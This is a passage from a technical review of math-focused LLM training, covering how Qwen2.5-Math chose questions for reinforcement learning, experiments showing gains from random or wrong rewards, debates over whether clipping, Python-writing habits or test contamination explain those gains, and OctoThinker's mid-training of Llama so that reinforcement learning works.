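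The Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report presents the further rise in scores from Qwen2-Math to Qwen2.5-Math, 5.0 points at 7B, as evidence that corpus v2 works. But Qwen2.5-Math also started from Qwen2.5 instead of Qwen2, and the report describes Qwen2.5 as better at language, code and reasoning. The scores don't show how much of the 5 points came from the new corpus and how much from the better starting model.

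### Choosing questions for reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues used fine-tuned models to answer each candidate question eight times, and kept the 66,000 questions with two to five correct answers. They dropped questions with six or more correct answers because the model could already solve them, and those with none or one because the model "lacks the fundamental capability to learn from them".

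That comes close to an admission that reinforcement learning, at least as they used it, can't teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves already. If a model solves a question 40% of the time, the question has a 0.84 probability of passing the filter. At 5% the probability falls to 0.06, and at 1% to 0.003. If a mathematical stage raises the model's success rate on a question from 1% to 25%, the probability of passing rises to 0.63, so reinforcement learning can probably use a question that the filter would almost certainly have discarded.

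The filter suits GRPO, whose updates are strongest when about half the answers in a group are correct. The team sampled 32 answers per question in training, so a question with a 25% success rate would produce no correct answers in only about one in 10,000 groups.

The team excluded hard questions even though its reward would have given some signal on them. It combined a checking program's verdict $r_v$, which is 1 or 0, with the score $r_m$ of a learned reward model:

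$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Correct answers get a reward between 0 and 1 and wrong ones a reward between −1 and 0, so a correct answer always beats a wrong one. As with DeepSeekMath's reward model, the wrong answers in a group still get different rewards, but the team evidently did not think this was enough to learn from.

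### Training with wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate the reward has to be for training to improve a model. (Zhihong Shao, who led the work on DeepSeekMath, is a different researcher.) They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B after its mathematical stage but before any post-training, and trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics questions. Each run used a different rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training, and the table gives the change in that score after 300 steps.

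| Reward | An answer gets 1 if | Change on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it is right | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the model before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | +13.8 |

In the incorrect-reward test, the model trained only on questions whose majority answer was wrong. With random rewards, it gained 15 to 20 points when each answer had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward. At 0% it learned nothing, as expected, because every answer got the same reward.

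Correct rewards added 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. The pattern was similar on AIME 2024, where correct rewards added 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Other model families mostly did not respond this way. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every non-random reward, including the incorrect one. Llama and OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, though OLMo2-7B gained substantially from correct ones. Two published methods that train without reliable labels or with a single example matched the gains from correct rewards on Qwen models but often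 did not improve the others. Many papers had tested new reinforcement learning methods only on Qwen, so some of their results may not hold for other families.

### The starting score

A low starting score makes any gain look larger, and 49.4% may be too low. Yang and colleagues measured 55.4% for the same model on the full MATH test with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. The random-reward run still scored about 15 points above 55.4%, although the test sets aren't quite the same.

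The prompt format also affects scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when the question is put in the official chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Without this format, the untrained model scored about as high as some of the trained models, so a good part of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the format. Shao and colleagues also found that the starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it a lot.

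### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math does and other models don't, and found that it often writes Python. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers on MATH500 contained code, although it had no way to run any. It wrote a program, followed it with a predicted output, sometimes correct to many digits, and drew its answer from that. Accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper has 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

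Training made the model answer with code more often. With most rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps, and with random rewards it rose more slowly to 95.6%. If code worked as well on the questions that switched to it as on those already answered with code, this change alone would bring accuracy to about 59.5%, which is 10 of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that, averaged over the rewards, 58% of the net gain came from questions where the model switched from words to code.

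The researchers then directly increased the use of code. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with a reward only for the word "python" also raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation because they show that more code causes higher scores in this model.

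The mathematical training stage probably helped make code useful in the model's answers. The general model Qwen2.5-7B, from the family that Qwen2.5-Math started from, wrote code in 92% of its answers, but scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. The comparison is imperfect because Shao and colleagues gave the mathematical model a system prompt and the general model none. They suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's training text contained many solutions with code, but they could not inspect it.

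Code doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their account predicts. The incorrect reward worked just as well as before on MATH500, but less well on harder tests. They suggest that training may also bring out other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

### How a random reward could change anything

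A random reward favours correct and wrong answers equally. This is true even if most answers are correct, because GRPO compares answers within a group, so most of the answers it makes less likely would also be correct. Averaged over many random rewards, the advantage of every answer is zero.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move on one set of samples, breaks this balance. Once a token's probability ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, only negative advantages still have an effect, and below $1-\varepsilon$ only positive ones do. For random rewards, the average push on the token is then

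$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

with $\mu$ a positive number. Clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its old probability whenever it strays too far.

For very likely tokens, though, clipping can only push the probability up. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, but it can still fall below 0.68 and get pushed back up. A token that started at 0.05 can reach both limits, 0.04 and 0.06. So on average, clipping favours whatever the model was already very likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python.

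To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Two of them reduced training to one update per set of samples, as in DeepSeekMath, so clipping had no effect. Over 650 steps, none of these runs showed the steady rise in code use and accuracy seen in the run with clipping. But runs without clipping were very unstable, and some improved a lot by chance with other random seeds, which makes the comparison less decisive.

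Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the mechanism and say that reasoning in code is one example of the behaviour it can amplify. They also write that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Were the test questions in the training data?

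Wu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5 had already seen the tests. They gave models the first part of a question and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. One MATH500 question asks for how many integers $n > 1$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given the first 40%, which doesn't include $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question when given the same text.

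This table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, completed it exactly. The May 2025 version of the LiveMathBench test came out after Qwen2.5.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

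When shown only the first 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Reasoning is unlikely to explain this, since the missing part often contains information needed to solve the problem. The zero scores on the newer tests also make it unlikely that Qwen is simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end. Together, these results are very strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised many of the older questions.

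It doesn't yet show that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from integers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. No model can have seen these problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. The answers are long decimals that models rarely get exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

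$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the true one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher with a single answer than the original model did with the best of sixteen. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from memory rather than from Qwen's stronger mathematics, because strong mathematics should have helped here too.

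That last step goes a little too far, because the new problems are a different kind of task as well as unfamiliar. MATH questions mostly require finding a method, while these require carrying out a long calculation without mistakes, so a habit that helps with one may do little for the other. Wu and colleagues report that the model gave its tokens a typical probability of about 0.5 on the ten-step problems, much lower than for correct answers on MATH500. By the clipping argument, random rewards should therefore do little on the new problems, whether the high probabilities on MATH500 came from memory or from real skill.

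### Qwen's own filter

Yang and colleagues had tried to keep the test questions out of the corpora. They treated a text as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with a test question and the longest common subsequence of the two (the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed) exceeded 60% of the length. They checked pretraining data against tests such as GSM8K and MATH, and post-training data against every test they reported. They even removed a MATH training problem that asks for the remainder when $1 + 2 + \dots + 10$ is divided by 8, because the test set asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9.

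Despite the filter, the mathematical model could still complete 54.6% of MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B, which did not go through the separate mathematical stage, completed 21.2%, so some of the memorization must have happened before that stage. The mathematical stage probably more than doubled the effect.

A gap in the filter might explain this. The filter removed a text only if it met both conditions, and Yang and colleagues do not specify which length they used for the 60% rule. If they used the whole document's length, a web page with one test question among fifty other problems would pass. The models that wrote the synthetic text may also have memorised test questions and repeated them, though the filter should have caught exact copies. Outsiders cannot check either explanation because Alibaba has not published the corpora.

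### Signs of memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) later looked for memorised answers in the internal workings of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with wrong rewards. They tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On MATH500, the perplexity of the answers fell during training, while that of the whole text, questions included, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity on the answers stayed high.

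They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see where the improvement came from. In Qwen, copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a store of facts, restored much of the gain up to layer 20 and much less from layer 21 on. Llama showed no similar pattern. They could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening selected neurons in these layers.

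These results fit the memory explanation well, but Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had newly learned to solve would also meet that definition, so some of the neurons may be involved in solving problems. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and existing skill, so memory isn't the whole explanation even in their account.

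### Gains outside Qwen

If contamination were the only cause, random rewards should not improve a model that hasn't memorised the answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and dispute both earlier explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found. Both teams saw large differences between runs, so neither has clearly shown whether clipping helps or hurts.

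Chen and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A distilled Llama model, trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. This is weaker evidence against contamination than they suggest because, as they note, both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH500. The distilled model also writes long answers, and the 8,192-token limit in their main run with it may have lowered its starting score.

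They propose that what matters is how strong the model is relative to the questions. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, these answers would together receive an advantage of $n(G-n)/G$ before normalisation. Random rewards take away part of this, and the expected loss and its variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

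In a group of 16, the variance is 1.0 with 8 correct answers and 0.44 with 14, which explains why the accuracy of stronger models fluctuates less during training. It doesn't explain why accuracy should rise, because the expected loss exactly equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so correct answers get no push on average. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but that doesn't change the average.

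Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

The clearest evidence for gains without memorised answers comes from OLMo-2, whose mid-training checkpoints improved in some runs on newly generated arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues went further and replaced each training question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. They trained a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training on this input with random rewards, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

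The training included no question whose answer the model could have recalled and no correct answer to reward. It seems to have strengthened a general way of working through problems that the instruction triggers. The 68.5% result is less dramatic than it looks, because picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers. It also appears to conflict with the flat results that Shao and colleagues got from OLMo2-7B. They tested on MATH500, which is much harder than synthetic arithmetic, and that may explain the difference.

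### Which explanation fits which result

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. Still, some of the results favour one explanation over the others.

Contamination best explains why random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024 but the wrong and weak rewards added at most 4.5 on AIME 2025. A habit of writing code should help about equally in both years, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete questions only from 2024. Each year has 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions, and without the completion test the difference between years would be weak evidence of contamination.

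The 15-point gain from a single sentence about Python suggests an effect of habit and format, since there was no training to change anything else. Memory may still have contributed, because Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete questions. Perhaps the model memorised solutions that contained code, and writing code helps it recall them. That would also explain why it stops using code when a familiar question is retold as a different story, as Shao and colleagues observed. But they also found that it keeps its accuracy when only the numbers change, which it could not do by recalling answers. Qwen2.5-Math probably has both memorised answers and a method that works on similar problems, and MATH500 scores can't be used to distinguish the two.

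Neither contamination nor code can explain OLMo-2's gains on new arithmetic problems. Something about the mid-trained model must make it easier to improve, but nobody has identified what. Clipping may contribute in some set-ups, but the experiments conflict, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

The gains from random rewards are unusual evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever they bring out must have been in the model before reinforcement learning began. But where that is a memorised answer, the earlier training taught the model the answer to a test question rather than how to solve it. Correct rewards could also do more than bring out what was already there, at least on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where the trained model's single answers beat the best of sixteen from the original model.

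The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and use random rewards as a control. The same precautions make sense for studies of mid-training. If mid-training on mathematics appears to help reinforcement learning on MATH500, it may have taught the model mathematics, or its data may have included the test questions. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only with a test newer than the training data.

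## OctoThinker: mid-training Llama so that reinforcement learning works

Alibaba has not published Qwen's training text, so nobody can check directly which part of it makes the models respond so well to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.2-3B, which responds badly, on different mixtures of mathematical text to see which ones would make it behave more like Qwen2.5-3B. They called the resulting models OctoThinker.

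### The same training on two models

OctoThinker first trained both base models with identical GRPO settings. Each step used 128 questions from a set of about 8,000 published by Zeng and colleagues, with 16 answers per question, at most 4,096 tokens per answer and no KL term. It tracked the models' progress on GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and AMC23 (a 2023 American competition).

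Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer during training, and its scores rose substantially. Llama gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K, while its answers quickly lengthened to the 4,096-token limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had noted in an online progress report, *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling*, that Llama typically put an answer in a box at once and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

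The way GRPO assigns credit may explain why training did not correct this. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so an update that rewards a lucky first guess also reinforces the repetition after it. Without a KL term, there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. Llama also writes little or no working before the boxed answer, so there are few worked solutions to reward. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspected that the difference between the models came from pretraining.

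### Checking, backtracking and subgoals

Gandhi and colleagues had studied the same contrast a few months earlier with the puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose the puzzle because it requires search and planning but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

They looked for four habits in the models' answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count how often each occurred. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and even more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times larger. About 30 steps into training, Qwen's answers became much longer and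 more accurate, and this coincided with more verification and backtracking. Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout training.

To test whether the habits cause the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use particular habits and no others. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions that used the habits but reached the wrong result worked just as well. When meaningless placeholder text of the same length replaced the reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, no better than without fine-tuning. At least for Countdown, this is strong evidence that the habits matter more than the length or correctness of the examples.

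Their last experiment comes closest to mid-training. They had Qwen-2.5-32B sort pages from OpenWebMath into those that showed the habits and those that hardly did. The model then rewrote every page as a question, a line of thought and an answer, which gave two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama learned as well as Qwen in reinforcement learning after continued pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after the second.

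The two sets differed in more than their source pages, though, because Qwen was instructed to include the habits only when it rewrote pages for the first set. Some of the habits may therefore have come from Qwen rather than from the web, where they are rare. Gandhi and colleagues seldom found backtracking or verification in a sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, another mathematical dataset. The second set still shows that rewriting web pages into a tidy question-and-answer format is not enough to make Llama learn Countdown.

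Strikingly, 8.3 million tokens were enough, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 2,400 times as many in each of their smaller tests. But a player can do well at Countdown with good habits and no knowledge, while competition mathematics depends much more on knowledge.

### FineMath and MegaMath

Wang and colleagues first asked which mathematical web text to use. Hugging Face's FineMath consists of pages that a classifier selected from an existing web dataset because they explain mathematics clearly and step by step. The classifier scores pages from 0 to 5, and the subset FineMath-4plus keeps only those that score at least 4.

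*MegaMath* is much larger, with 371.6 billion tokens, of which 279 billion are web text, 28.1 billion code and 64.5 billion synthetic text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted the web text from the original HTML of 99 Common Crawl snapshots because common extraction tools often drop formulas. They converted the formulas to LaTeX before extracting the text, then used fastText classifiers to find the mathematical pages, much as DeepSeek had. In an experiment on TinyLlama-1B, a small open model, keeping the formulas raised the average over five mathematics tests from 22.0% to 23.8%.

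Developers have since used MegaMath in pretraining too. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open general model, describes MegaMath's web and code portions as the model's main mathematical corpus at that stage. The same pages can thus be pretraining data for one model and mid-training data for another.

The part that matters most for OctoThinker is MegaMath-Web-Pro, a selection of 15.1 billion tokens. To make it, Zhou and colleagues scored the web pages with FineMath's own classifier and required a 4 for older pages but only a 3 for recent ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, then removed noise from each page and reorganised it into something denser and easier to learn from. In their tests on TinyLlama, Web-Pro beat FineMath-4plus by at least 4 points. (Fan Zhou and Zengzhi Wang led both MegaMath and OctoThinker, so the OctoThinker experiments compare their own corpus with a rival's.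 The Zhou who led LIMA is a different researcher.)

### Testing the web text

In each of the smaller tests, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value, and then ran reinforcement learning with the same settings as before. The first test used only web text. Besides FineMath-4plus and Web-Pro, they tried MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a larger corpus they had made from MegaMath in a similar way, using their own classifier and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the rewriter. The corpus sizes below are their counts, and the number of passes over each corpus is 20 billion divided by its size.

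| Corpus | Size (tokens) | Passes | Rewritten by a language model | Gain after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus | 9.6B | 2.1 | No | Marginal |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 13.0B | 1.5 | Yes | Large |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | 73.8B | 0.3 | Yes | Large |

Before reinforcement learning, all three corpora had improved Llama by similar amounts, with the two from MegaMath slightly ahead. The large difference appeared only after reinforcement learning. The model trained on FineMath-4plus still behaved as Llama had, boxing an answer first and then writing "Solution" repeatedly until it reached the length limit.

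The test format may explain why the base models' scores predicted so little of the trouble in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested base models with worked examples in the prompt, which show the model how to set out a solution, but in reinforcement learning the model gets only the question. A model can apparently have learned enough mathematics to do well with examples and still not write out its working without them.

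Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, and their ICML 2025 abstract calls FineMath-4plus "lower-quality". That may be right, but the corpora differ in several ways. Repetition is probably not the cause, because Web-Pro and Web-Pro-Max both worked well even though training covered one of them 1.5 times and less than a third of the other. Rewriting is a more plausible explanation. The same classifier selected pages for FineMath-4plus and Web-Pro, but only the Web-Pro pages were then rewritten by a post-trained Llama, which may have made them read more like a chat model's answers.

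Rewriting can't account for everything, however, because newer pages gave better results even without it. Zhou and colleagues also trained TinyLlama on pages from single years, selected by the classifier but apparently not yet rewritten. After 5 billion tokens, the average score was 31.9% with pages from 2024, 28.3% with FineMath-4plus and only 18.6% with pages from 2014. But these are base scores, which hardly differed between the corpora in OctoThinker. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to mid-train Llama on the same pages with and without rewriting and then apply reinforcement learning to both models. Wang and colleagues report no such run.

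### Adding worked solutions and instructions

Next, Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. One version used short solutions from MegaMath-QA, which language models had extracted from web pages and tidied up. The other used OpenR1-Math-220K, a set of long solutions in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often checks its steps and starts again.

Short and long solutions both raised the base model's scores only marginally. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with short solutions did no better than the one trained on web text alone, while the model trained with long solutions did considerably better. This roughly fits Gandhi and colleagues' results, since the long solutions contain the habits that Llama lacks. The comparison is a little unfair to the short solutions, because during reinforcement learning Wang and colleagues allowed the model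 trained with long solutions 8,192 tokens per answer and the other model 4,096.

Long solutions also made reinforcement learning unstable. Answers would suddenly become much longer, and scores would drop. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies.

They first gave 1% of the mixture to general instructions and conversations, leaving 89% web text and 10% solutions. That is only about 200 million tokens, and of a kind that normally belongs to post-training. The effect depended on the type of solution in the mixture:

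- With short solutions, the model overtook the version without instruction data after about 200 steps, and the length of its answers rose more smoothly.
- With long solutions, the model did better after about 150 steps, but its scores still fell in the end.

OctoThinker then changed the prompt, which had consisted of the problem between the words "Question" and "Answer". The new prompt describes a conversation in which the assistant thinks first and then gives its answer in a box. With this prompt, answers grew longer gradually instead of suddenly, though scores still declined late in training.

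The new prompt instructs the model to do what Llama had failed to do at the outset, but the original comparison between Llama and Qwen used the plain prompt. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the prompt rather than the models. Zeng and colleagues got a larger Llama to improve without mid-training, so at least some Llama models can learn from reinforcement learning alone.

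The third remedy, raising the limit on answer length in stages, worked. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 up to step 320 and 8,192 up to step 400, instead of allowing 8,192 from the beginning. Training remained stable for all 400 steps, and scores kept rising. A likely reason is that a rambling answer hits the limit before it reaches a result and so gets no reward, which favours answers that finish. It is unknown whether training would have stayed stable beyond step 400.

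Mid-training on long solutions made larger gains from reinforcement learning possible, but Wang and colleagues also had to change the reinforcement learning to get those gains reliably.

### More tokens, same base score

Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 billion tokens of Web-Pro-Max and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints scored about the same, far above the 20-billion-token one. After it, the 100-billion-token model scored higher than both of the others.

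A developer judging by base scores would have stopped at 70 billion tokens and missed this gain. Similarly, Mao and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints had equal scores but then improved by very different amounts. Checkpoints with equal average scores may also differ in how many questions GRPO could learn from, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

The extra 30 billion tokens may not explain all of the improvement. The three checkpoints come from a single run with a cosine schedule, so they differ in learning rate as well as in tokens. If the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, as in the other tests, it was at about 91% of the peak after 20 billion tokens, 29% after 70 billion and 10% at the end. The last checkpoint was therefore closer to convergence than the others, and that alone might make a model easier to improve. Web-Pro-Max also has only 73.8 billion tokens, so if the run went through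 the corpus in order, most of the text after the first 70 billion tokens was repeated. Three separate runs, each with a full learning-rate decay, would have been a cleaner comparison.

### The final recipe

Wang and colleagues mid-trained the final models in two stages, at sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, each model trained on about 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the 3B model. Web-Pro-Max made up 72.5% of the mixture, so the model went through it about twice. The rest of the mixture was 10% general web text, 10% synthetic passages that combine mathematical text with code, 5% short questions and answers, and 2.5% code.

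OctoThinker then made three copies of the model from the first stage and trained each on 20 billion more tokens, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value. This second stage takes little compute compared with the first, and it can start from any point in the first stage, where the learning rate is constant. The three copies shared 70% of their training data and differed only in the worked solutions they were trained on.

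| Data | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| General web text | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Instructions and conversations | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenR1 (long solutions) | 15% | 10% | – |
| AM-DeepSeek-Distilled (long solutions) | 15% | – | – |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 (short solutions) | – | 10% | 17.5% |
| NuminaMath-1.5 (short solutions) | – | 10% | 10% |
| MegaMath-QA (short solutions) | – | – | 2.5% |

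Wang and colleagues chose the 30% share of solutions after trying 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in runs of 10 billion tokens, each followed by reinforcement learning. Results improved up to 30% and then levelled off, which they attribute to repetition and a lack of variety in the solutions. The source of the questions also mattered a great deal in these runs. OpenR1 and OpenMathInstruct-2 draw on structured datasets such as GSM8K and MATH, while MegaMath-QA comes from ordinary web pages, and Wang and colleagues preferred the sets that most resembled competition tests. This is a sensible way to raise scores on such tests, but part of the gain may come from practice on very similar problems and might not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

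The next table gives the 3B base models' scores, before any reinforcement learning.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | After stage one | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| MATH500 | 7.4% | 22.4% | 25.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| AMC23 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |

On MATH500, the first stage added 15 points, and the second added another 3.4 to 9 with a tenth as many tokens. But the second stage changed the data mixture and decayed the learning rate at the same time. No branch decayed the learning rate on the first stage's mixture, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the worked solutions and how much from the decay. The AMC23 scores are very weak evidence because the test has only 40 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 2.5 points.

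The first stage may not have needed to be so long. In the earlier MegaMath work, Zhou and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with less web text and more synthetic material, and reached 56.2% on GSM8K and 25.1% on MATH. OctoThinker's first stage used four times as many tokens and reached 56.0% and 24.9%. Going by the 100-billion-token experiment, the longer training could still have improved the results of reinforcement learning, but Zhou and colleagues did not apply it to their model, so nobody has compared the two models after reinforcement learning.

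### How good is the match with Qwen?

Wang and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, the 3B Long model performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B and consistently better than the original Llama. The Hybrid and Short models were slightly behind, mainly on the harder tests. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say more precisely how the Long model compares with Qwen2.5-3B.

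After reinforcement learning, the order of the branches reversed. As a base model, Long was the weakest of the three on GSM8K and MATH500, trailing Short by 5.6 points on MATH500, yet it ended up the strongest. This is a second case in which base scores didn't predict the outcome, and this one doesn't depend on different learning rates. The reversal occurred only in the 3B models. At 1B, Long was still slightly worse than the other branches after reinforcement learning, perhaps because a model that small makes too many mistakes in a long solution to benefit from it.

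Wang and colleagues also mid-trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same recipe, which raised its MATH500 score from 20.8% to between 37.8% and 42.6%, but they ran reinforcement learning only on the 1B and 3B models. The 8B model might well need mid-training less, because it starts with almost three times the 3B model's score and Zeng and colleagues improved it without mid-training. PRISM examines whether the approach works in other model families.

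Thirty per cent of the Long branch's data, or about 6 billion tokens, consists of solutions distilled from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Llama thus picked up some of the results of another model's post-training, as with Qwen2.5-Math's synthetic text. Wang and colleagues list building such a base model without distillation as future work. The long solutions can't be responsible for most of the improvement, because the Short branch came close to Qwen without them. But even the Short branch was trained mainly on web pages that a post-trained Llama had rewritten and on largely synthetic solutions. We therefore can't tell from OctoThinker whether mathematical text as people wrote it would have been enough.

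Qwen2.5-3B is also an awkward standard because it may have memorised some of the answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH500 and AMC questions from memory, and if the 3B model can too, its scores on two of the four tests overstate its ability. A Llama that reached the same scores without memorised answers would then be better at mathematics. But OctoThinker's own data may also contain test questions. Zhou and colleagues removed MegaMath documents that shared 13 consecutive words with any of 12 benchmarks, about 0.01% of the total, but this filter, like DeepSeek's, misses reworded questions. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter for the solution sets they added in the second stage, some of which come from the same sources as the tests. All four tests predate the newest data in OctoThinker's mixtures, so equal scores on them don't establish that the two models are equally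 good at mathematics.

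## A synthetic arithmetic test of pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning

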